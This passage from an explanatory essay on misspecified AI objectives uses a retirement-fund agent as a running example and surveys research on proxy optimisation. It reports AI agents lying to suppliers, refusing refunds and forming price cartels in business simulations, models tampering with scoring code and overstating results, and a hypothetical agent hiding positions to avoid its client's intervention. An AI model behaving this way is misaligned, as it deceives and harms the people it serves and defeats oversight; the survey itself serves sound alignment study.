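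That need not be a disaster, but the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which it becomes one. The first, compactness, requires that for any chosen level of benefit, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded region. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature has a low enough minimum value. When both hold, the agent eventually reduces the person's benefit below any given level. Conversely, without compactness there is always some incomplete proxy that avoids this result.

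In the table, H's result depends on how low liquidity can fall. She ends with 4.25 if it can't fall below 1 unit, but with about −15.7 if it can fall to about a millionth of a unit, and lowering the floor further makes her result worse without limit. Real liquidity can't fall below the point where nobody will buy the holdings at any price, but that is low enough to harm someone who lives off her savings.

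The model assumes that everything a person values competes for the same resources. This is reasonable for liquidity, because investors often expect a higher return for locking their money up, but much less so for the lives of strangers. Killing strangers normally gains H nothing, so an agent that gave their lives no weight would mostly leave them alone. In Nay's story, the crash is profitable only because the agent has bet on it. The theorem therefore makes omissions look more dangerous than they usually are, although a more capable agent would presumably find more ways to profit at the expense of what its goal leaves out.

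### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth thinks the theorem explains proxy failure badly, and objects to compactness from two directions.

It can hold when the proxy does no harm. Suppose H starts with 4 units in each feature instead of 8, so her benefit is 4.00, and liquidity can't fall below 1 unit. The agent again ends with 19 units in the other feature and 1 in liquidity, but this time H's benefit rises, to 4.25. She started with 12 of her 20 units unused, and the gain from using them outweighed the loss of liquidity.

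Compactness can also fail even when pursuing the proxy does a lot of harm. The condition rules out any measure of benefit that has a lowest possible value. If there is a limit to how bad H's life can get, the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent would still strip away her liquidity in exactly the same way.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. The person must currently have more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits, and losing all of it must leave her worse off than she is now, whatever she gains elsewhere. H very likely meets this condition, because she can presumably sell her savings today and no quoted balance would make up for holdings she could never sell. If so, pursuing the balance to the end would leave her worse off than doing nothing.

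The paper replaces the condition but still reaches a similar conclusion against proxies, though a much weaker one, "worse off than now" rather than "arbitrarily badly off". Neth also concedes that all these results describe where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there. An agent with ten years to work might have reached only the second row of the table when H retires.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to keep the agent useful. One is to make it leave the omitted features alone. In the table, it would then stop at 12 and 8, with H better off than at the start. The other is to keep changing the proxy. At 16 and 4, an extra unit of liquidity is worth four times as much to H as an extra unit of wealth, so by then the designers should have told the agent to pursue liquidity. If they switch often enough, and the agent wastes nothing, H's benefit keeps rising until she reaches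 10 and 10. Neth's objection to the second method is hard to answer. The designers would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every moment, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

### Treating means as ends

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. H wants money for what she can do with it, so a reward for having money is a reward for a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can ruin the result.

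The paper's example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, which can be read as three kinds of year in H's life. An ordinary year is worth 0 to her and carries a 1 in 30 chance that she completes a large sum of savings. A year spent holding that sum is worth −1, because she is going without. The agent can then keep holding it or let her spend it. A year of spending is worth 20, and afterwards she goes back to ordinary years.

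If the agent always lets her spend the money, every 32 years include, on average, 30 ordinary years, one year of holding and one of spending. Her average is (20 − 1)/32, or about 0.59 a year, the best she can do.

Now suppose the agent's reward is the same as H's except that it gives 1 for each year of holding the sum. Letting her spend it earns the agent (20 + 1)/32, or about 0.66 a year, while holding it forever earns 1 a year. So the agent never lets her spend it, and she gets −1 a year for the rest of her life, the worst result possible in this example. Any reward for holding above about 0.65, roughly 3% of the reward for spending, has the same effect.

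Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by comparing a state's reward with its value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. Holding the sum has a reward of −1, but its value is 17.8 above that of an ordinary year because the spending comes next. With these numbers, a proxy of 91% reward and 9% value is enough to make the agent hoard. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however small the share of value, the agent will hoard if the final prize is large and rare enough.

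Designers can easily introduce this kind of confusion by accident. They often train an agent by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. People judge both what happens in a clip and how promising things look at the end of it, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happens. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single step and people do choose in this way, the learned reward is the value function itself, up to a constant. With the odds used here, the agent would then hoard whenever the prize was worth more than about 1.04.

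The paper cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The same paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with compulsive habits, whose reward is based on professionals' choices. The therapist earns a reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because that is a step towards recovery. A cured patient stops coming and earns it nothing more, so it keeps asking patients to resist for just one more minute.

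An agent that learned H's goals from the choices of savers or their advisers could easily make the same mistake. Someone choosing between two portfolios for a client of 40 will usually, and rightly, pick the one with the larger balance. The agent might conclude that a large balance is good in itself and discourage every withdrawal after H retires. Many retirees already spend less than they could, so this advice might not seem odd.

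Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only this three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real systems. They think a situation is risky when what people really want comes rarely and the agent can stay indefinitely in a promising state on the way to it. Retirement saving meets both conditions. The example differs from H's life in that it repeats forever and she will retire only once, but a reward that comes only once is even rarer.

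### A fixed goal and a very capable agent

The most ambitious result is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which considers goals that score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The paper argues that if such a goal is fixed in advance and the agent is capable enough, pursuing it tends to end in catastrophe. Every goal that Nay's designers gave FAI before the fiduciary instruction scored only outcomes.

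They define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. The first kind of agent knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes and will probably do little, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The best that such an agent can achieve is called the contemporary value. For H, it is roughly what she would have if her savings stayed where they were. The second kind knows the world perfectly and skilfully pursues a goal unrelated to what anyone wants. The best expected result from that is called the primordial value, which the researchers take to be far lower because a highly capable optimiser with a random goal would rearrange everything. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold between these two values.

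The theorem then gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the designers' real wishes if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ q)

V is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1. q is a number slightly above the primordial value, and D measures how far apart V and q are. Each outcome has an average chance, over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. p is the highest of these averages. The formula divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designers need to identify about 1/p of them.

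If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure because they suppose that fully describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives a figure that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. That may be true of complete histories of the world, but the theorem does not prove it.

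The assumption about learning is more doubtful. The first version of the theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. An agent that learned H would hate to be penniless on a Monday could then infer nothing about Tuesday. The researchers recognise this problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes come in groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may all be out of reach.

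Sometimes, though, a capable agent can nearly always reach a broad group of outcomes. "H's money stays in an insured account" describes an enormous number of possible histories, and the agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. This puts p close to 1, and with the other numbers unchanged, the theorem's bound is only about 4 bits. An agent that only did this would be safe but not very useful. Still, the bound can become trivial when the designers can describe a kind of outcome that is safe and easy to reach.

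The paper's other theorem concerns weaker agents, which pursue the proxy but are penalised for straying from the behaviour of an ignorant agent. However little information the proxy carries, some combination of proxy and restraint will do better than the contemporary value, provided that some of the ignorant agent's options are better than others. The researchers call this Goldilocks' Law. The limits on FAI's stock holdings follow the same pattern, with a moderate limit giving H the best median. The theorem proves that a good level of restraint exists, but it doesn't show the designers how to find it.

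In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise it. In H's market, the point where the median peaks is easy to calculate, but only for someone who already knows the stock's volatility and what H really wants. Designers who knew both could have written a better goal.

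The same paper stresses that training never produces a perfect maximiser, because models, data and computing time are all limited. Maier and colleagues count this as another way an agent can depart from what its designers intended. Theorems about perfect maximisers therefore don't apply directly to trained agents, and the imperfection can happen to help. For example, the neural network that Krabichler and Wunsch trained to minimise shortfall was far from the theoretical optimum, but its worst results were much less severe than those of the optimal strategy.

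### Experiments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was an early experimental test of how an agent's capability affects its response to a flawed reward. They trained agents of differing ability on such rewards in four simulated settings. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the real task. In some cases, performance on the real task dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain level of ability, so tests on a slightly weaker agent would have given little warning.

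*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, networks that learn to predict how people would rate an answer and that developers use to score language models during training. A second, "gold" model stood in for people's true preferences. As training against a reward model went on, the gold score rose and then fell, much like H's benefit in the table above. In one example from the paper of how this can happen, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model then produces longer answers that are no better.

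Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their curves might not hold for models powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models they tested were not.

Neth mentions two possible remedies from later work. One group scored answers with several reward models at once, and another stopped training early. Several proxies are probably safer than one, but they can all omit the same thing. FAI could satisfy three separate measures of H's wealth, none of which accounts for her being unable to sell her holdings.

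### When a proxy works well

Pursuing a goal harder does no harm if the goal is complete. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess as an example. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and every other position scores 0. The player cares about the queen only because it helps to win, so the reward doesn't need to score it separately. An agent that pursues this reward harder plays better chess.

An incomplete proxy can still work if it matches the goal across all the outcomes the agent can bring about. H's account balance would be a fairly good target for an agent that could buy only widely traded funds and could not borrow. Proxies also work well when there is a lot of waste to remove. If H had kept her savings for twenty years in an account that paid no interest, even a crude target would probably help her for some time.

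People can also watch the results and stop when things get worse. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and considers it plausible for public policy and for AI, if the system lets people switch it off. But someone has to notice the decline, which is difficult when the damage appears late. The second client would have had no reason to stop FAI 2.0, because her statement kept improving until the day she tried to sell.

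## Do today's AI systems behave like this?

Some AI systems sometimes behave like this. When researchers tell language models to make as much money as they can, many lie to suppliers, refuse refunds or fix prices. This is more like Nay's plane crash than his gamble or his paper fortune, because the agent makes money at other people's expense. But some models earn as much or more under the same instruction without lying. Models that advise savers tend to recommend fairly ordinary portfolios, though they make little use of much of what the client tells them.

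The experiments closest to H's case have a model run a business or a fund, or advise an invented client, so each matches only part of it.

### A vending machine and a bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds at any time. According to its instructions, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and unrealised profits do not count.

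The rule about unrealised profits prevents a repeat of FAI 2.0's failure, since unsold drinks add nothing to the score. But the score still doesn't measure effects on suppliers, customers and rivals. A vending business also offers little chance to bet with borrowed money, so the simulation can't show whether a model would gamble as the first agent did.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three new models with earlier ones. The balances below come from solo runs. The conduct described comes from both solo runs and the "arena", a version in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

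| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |
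| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts for months, though it had used that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competitor that it was currently paying the discounted prices it had requested, and the competitor matched them.

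Refunds show the same pattern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded $8.54 over six arena games. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 decided it could save money by not answering refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

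This is specification gaming if the machine's owner wanted an honest business. The instruction doesn't mention honesty, but a real owner would surely take it for granted. Opus 5 may well have been right about its score, though, because the simulation has no regulator to punish a cartel, and a model that wrote to management about a problem got only an automatic reply. A real business that treated customers this way would risk losing them and being sued.

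The model at the top of the table never lied, so misconduct was not necessary for a high score. The table can't show whether the other models would have earned less by being honest.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured how often such behaviour occurred in 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another during 20 simulated years in the arena. An AI judge and automatic checks against the simulator's records classed 12.6% of the emails as false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. About two thirds of these were false claims and about a fifth involved collusion. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. The true share may be higher, because the judge caught only 57% of the misconduct in a sample of 50 emails that a researcher labelled by hand.

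A model was more likely to send such an email to a recipient that had recently sent it one. Low stock also seemed to make misconduct more likely, but this link was weaker when other AI judges did the classifying. Li and colleagues found no relation between a model's profits when running alone and its rate of misconduct, although the theorems about proxies might lead one to expect more misconduct from more capable models. They compared only twelve models, so they could have missed a modest relation.

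### Real shops and real money

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The instruction was milder: the model was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model never paid some of the refunds it had promised and offered to meet customers face to face, dressed in a blazer and tie. This behaviour looks more like incompetence than the skilful pursuit of a bad goal.

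Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, so the designers wrote down some of the limits that Vending-Bench leaves unstated.

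All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. A model that never opened a business would have ranked higher, because it would have lost nothing. Nothing suggests that Astra held back in order to win, but profit over three days is a poor measure of business skill when every business is losing money.

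### Fund managers who changed their goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a job much closer to FAI's. Four models from 2024 managed a simulated investment fund. One version of the instruction was simply "Your goal is to maximize the profits of Apex Capital." Every quarter, the model received a budget, a list of stocks and analysts' forecasts, and it could look up each company's carbon emissions. The researchers made the polluting companies much more profitable, so the model had to choose between profit and the climate.

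Over 30 quarters, they then sent the model news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal, but never told it to change its original one. They measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget spent on stocks that fit the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift was 0.2.

The models told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two most capable of the four, scored above 0.9, which means they almost completely abandoned profit. When the researchers swapped the two goals, drift was 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers also told the model that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions, or gave the equivalent instruction for the other goal.

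These agents made the opposite mistake to FAI. An agent that cared only about its literal instruction would have ignored the emails, because emissions weren't part of its goal. The most effective messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by arguing that a change of direction would help other people. The passengers on Nay's plane needed an agent with this concern for people its instruction didn't mention. But if H's agent were this easy to persuade, anyone could redirect her savings by sending it a moving email.

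Another experiment resembles saving for retirement and then spending the money. The model's instructions were to maximise returns until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its polluting stocks. Three of the four models often failed to switch properly, and the failures grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell what it already held. The other models also failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

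This looks like the hoarding that Marklund and colleagues derived from rewarding a means as an end, but the cause was probably different. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. The models seem to have copied their own past behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that had spent twenty years building up H's savings might keep doing so for the same reason. Newer models may do better, but Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare them, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

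### Advice to savers

Many people who use AI for their retirement will ask for advice rather than hand over their money. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to act as financial advisers to 1,000 invented clients. Each model saw a detailed profile of the client and a menu of 20 investment products. It had no score to maximise, but had to recommend percentages that added up to 100 and explain its choice.

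The portfolios were moderately diversified, about as concentrated as five or six equal holdings, so nothing in the results resembles FAI's gamble. The problem was how the language models chose them. Ross and Lo used simple statistical models to predict each recommendation from the client's profile. For most of the language models, the client's own description of her risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the time until she needed the money mattered much less, and income hardly at all. The full GPT-5.4 drew on a wider range of facts than the others.

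A client's stated tolerance for risk can be a bad proxy for how much risk she should take. H, for example, might feel bold on the day she fills in the form, but she needs the money for necessities. Letting the models search the web helped in some ways. For instance, GPT-4o relied less on a few facts when choosing cash holdings, but more on them when choosing stocks. The GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios after searching.

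*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a finding that language models respond about three times as strongly as human advisers to a client's declared risk tolerance. What a client declares often changes with her mood or the wording of the question, so she could get two very different portfolios within a week even if her finances stayed the same.

Warning the models about this noise made the recommendations of some of them steadier, partly because they relied more on the client's age instead, but it also raised the recommendations for the most cautious clients. Asking the client a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it removed nearly all of the swing in the advice when she corrected her answer, and the advice still changed when she confirmed that her attitude had changed.

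If H says nothing about risk, her result may depend on which model she uses. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) finds that GPT leans moderately aggressive and varies the most, Gemini is moderately risky and very consistent, and Llama is more cautious. All three adjust by different amounts when researchers specify an investor's age, wealth and experience.

### Coding and research tasks

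In the best-known early case, from 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

Language models do similar things when a program checks their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In a task that rewarded fast programs, for example, it sometimes interfered with the measurement of speed instead of making the program faster, which is like entering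 a larger number on H's statement.

Such cases are hard to count because someone has to judge whether an odd solution is a cheat. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. A program that follows the description must then fail, so any pass means that the model prioritized passing the tests over following the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks. It cheated much less when the researchers gave it a way to stop and report the contradiction.

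Anthropic reported in 2025 that its models Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 wrote code tailored to particular tests about two thirds less often than Sonnet 3.7 had. Cheating can also affect published results. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating.

A model can also do badly and report that it did well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated their results. H could be misled in the same way if she had to judge her agent by its own reports.

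### Did the models misread the request?

The cartels are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the person wanted. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

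Misunderstanding doesn't explain o3's behaviour either. After o3 had exploited the scoring in a task, METR asked it whether its approach matched what the user intended, and it answered no all ten times.

The false claims in the vending emails are harder to interpret, and researchers who worked on the same simulations describe them differently. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on a study in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung found a broad pattern of misconduct among 20 models. Soltes says the misconduct, from withheld refunds to price-fixing, was "not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to raise profits.

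Li and colleagues are more cautious. They had a summary of the model's reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails, and only 33 of these summaries explicitly confirmed an intention to mislead or collude. Most of the 33 involved collusion. Their main AI judge did not find confirmed intent behind any of the 131 false factual claims. These counts are lower bounds, since a model's intentions may not appear in a summary. The judge also found 69 emails that looked innocent but whose accompanying reasoning showed that the model knew it was misrepresenting something.

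Many of the false claims may have been careless. All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts the model could have checked in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Soltes is probably right about the cartels, but the evidence doesn't show whether most of the false claims were lies. Even the careless ones were mistakes about facts, such as whether a payment had gone through, rather than about what the machine's owner wanted.

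### How much depends on the instruction?

Perhaps the models were ruthless because their designers asked them to be. In at least some versions of Vending-Bench, the model is told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. Li and colleagues searched the instructions used in the arena and found no terms related to deception or collusion, but a model could read "whatever it takes" as permission for both. The scoring may also encourage ruthlessness. In the experiments that Soltes and Jung describe, the models had to pay for the text they generated, so thinking cost money. Some went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly.

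The wording of a prompt changes how models behave. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing models secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness and accepted anyway, but it accepted less often when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually refused, citing fairness, but it accepted one of the tools every time the researchers described it neutrally, so its refusals seem to have depended partly on the wording.

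Explicit limits in an AI system's instructions have had mixed results. TechRepublic mentions a test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier work on collusion in which a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism did.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested agents that set prices in a simulated market. The agents charged more than they would have under competition when they were told only to maximise profits. Telling them to avoid collusion lowered their profits, but the researchers do not accept this as evidence that the instruction worked.

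The same agents were bad at following other instructions literally. When the researchers told them to minimise prices, they kept a healthy profit margin, and when told to minimise profit, they still tried to keep it above zero. They apparently assumed that a business should make money. H might welcome an agent that fills gaps with sensible assumptions, but her designers would have to find out what those assumptions were before relying on them.

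### How much comes from training?

The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because models respond differently to the same instruction. Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game, while Opus 5.5, from the same company, joined none. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra never did. In the emails that Li and colleagues analysed, rates of misconduct ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. These rates varied over four times as much between models from the same company as between company averages.

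These differences must come largely from how the companies built and trained each model, but we can't tell from them which part of the training was responsible. The coding results give a stronger reason to suspect training that rewards scores. Companies train models on programming tasks that software marks, and a model that passes without doing the work earns the same reward as one that does it. This would explain why o3 exploited the scoring even though it knew users didn't want it to. Andon Labs suspects something similar in business tasks and thinks models then look for ways to justify what they have learned to do.

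Another possibility is that the models behave badly because they know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

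A model that thinks nobody is real may treat lying to a supplier like bluffing in poker, and might behave better with H's actual savings. It could also behave worse, if it was being careful because it suspected a test. Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation but still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoids the misconduct that others would easily detect, rather than the misconduct that would do the most harm. If this is right, H's agent would be least trustworthy on the work she found hardest to check.

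## Would a capable agent not simply know what the client meant?

It probably would, but an agent can know what H meant and still do something else. Language models now interpret most ordinary requests sensibly, which partly answers the old worry that machines would take instructions too literally. Understanding what H meant helps much less when the flawed goal comes from the agent's training rather than its instructions. It also can't supply an answer that H hasn't worked out herself.

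### The objection

An obvious objection to the retirement example is that a capable agent would understand what its client meant. People speak loosely all the time, and others understand them. When clients ask human advisers to look after their retirement, the advisers don't borrow nine times the client's savings. Capable language models understand people too, and an agent able to run FAI's portfolios would almost certainly notice that H needs to buy food. According to this objection, an agent that understands its client will do what she meant, so failures caused by taking instructions too literally should become rarer as agents improve.

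In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her AI safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) says that people often ask her a version of this question. They ask how a model could be smart enough to plan something devious but too dumb to see that nobody wants it.

### Why people understand loose requests

A human adviser knows a great deal about retirement that H doesn't need to spell out. He also wants roughly what other people want, and this helps him understand H's instructions more than it seems to.

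In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time until it happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. "Get my mother out" sounds like a safe request because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. You don't think of the terrible plans either, so you can't list them in advance.

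In many folk tales, wishes are granted to the letter. *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions the myth of Tithonus, among others, who receives immortality without youth and withers away. Yudkowsky concludes that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", and with such a genie you wouldn't need to word the wish at all.

The ease with which people understand one another is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose aims may be quite different from theirs. H's human adviser wouldn't crash planes, whatever he thought she meant by "optimize". He also has several chances to correct a bad first reading, because he asks questions, sees her again next quarter and can lose his licence, whereas FAI trades alone for years.

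Sometimes the client has not formed the preference that the agent would need to know. H may never have asked herself how much a bad outcome would have to improve before she gave up some chance of a good one. Even an agent that could read her mind might then find no preference between the squared penalty and the cubed one.

### Do models understand people?

In most everyday matters, capable agents do interpret instructions as the client meant them. Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot sent to clean up a room might not recognize that it should leave a carefully built house of cards alone. Now, she says, she can simply ask Gemini, Google's language model, and get the right answer.

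Knowledge of this kind can still be unstable. Dragan describes asking a model whether, if making people happy by improving their lives were very hard and costly, it would do something that only made them think they were happy. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model said no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes. H could not rely on an adviser whose view of borrowing changed depending on whether she asked for reasons. Newer models may be steadier, although their advice to savers still swings with how a client describes her appetite for risk.

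An agent may also understand people in general without understanding H. It may know that most retirees would hate to lose everything, but not that H has a large pension or supports a sister.

### Knowing and wanting

The classic reply to the objection is that an agent can understand what people meant and still not act on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an AI whose final goal is to make people happy and which does so in some horrible way, such as putting electrodes in their brains. The AI may understand that its programmers did not mean this. But its final goal is the one they wrote, so it takes their intentions into account only as far as they help or hinder that goal.

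The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, made a similar point with an analogy from evolution. In a passage of its 2017 research agenda that Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, MIRI notes that people have learned what natural selection "intended" sex for but still use contraception. Understanding the process that produced their desires hasn't made them want to serve it.

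Suppose FAI is built to maximise H's chance of reaching $1 million, and then learns that she would hate to risk ruin. Her feelings aren't part of that objective, so it still picks the gamble.

Her wishes do affect what the agent does if she might intervene. Suppose she would close the account if she ever saw it holding stock worth more than twice her savings. An agent that always holds the most this limit allows succeeds about 71% of the time, against 86% without a limit, so hiding its larger positions could raise its success rate by up to 15 percentage points. Yudkowsky's device similarly has an "Emergency Regret Button" and avoids outcomes in which the user presses it. In his story, a burning beam flattens the user before he can reach the button.

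Dragan argues more generally that an agent that sincerely believes people want what it is doing has no reason to hide anything, so people can see the problem and correct it. If it knows they would object, it has to hide what it is doing for its plan to work. Understanding people better may therefore make things worse when an agent has the wrong goal. Nay also thinks greater capability can both help and harm, since more capable systems predict intentions more accurately but also exploit a flawed goal more effectively.

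### How a model can know one thing and pursue another

Dragan's explanation is that developers set the goal by collecting people's ratings of the model's behaviour, and those ratings can be wrong. They don't extract the model's own understanding of what people want and train it to pursue that. In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another diner's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs up, so training rewards the break-in.

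The same could happen with quarterly statements. If reviewers give FAI high marks whenever H's balance rises, training reinforces whatever behavior raised it, including buying shares that she will never be able to sell. This happens even if the model has learned that she needs money she can spend, because the training doesn't use that knowledge.

The objection is therefore strong if the goal is in a prompt but weak if it is in a reward formula. Nay describes "maximize expected wealth" as a prompt, which the model reads, but he also writes that FAI pursues what H rewards during training. An agent that reads prompts well could see that a saver probably doesn't want the average taken literally, and might hold ordinary funds or ask her a question. A reward formula just scores the agent's trades. The agent never has to read it, so there is no loose wording to interpret sympathetically.

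### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued in October 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. People often misread him as saying that MIRI expected machines to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values. He later admitted that this was partly his fault.

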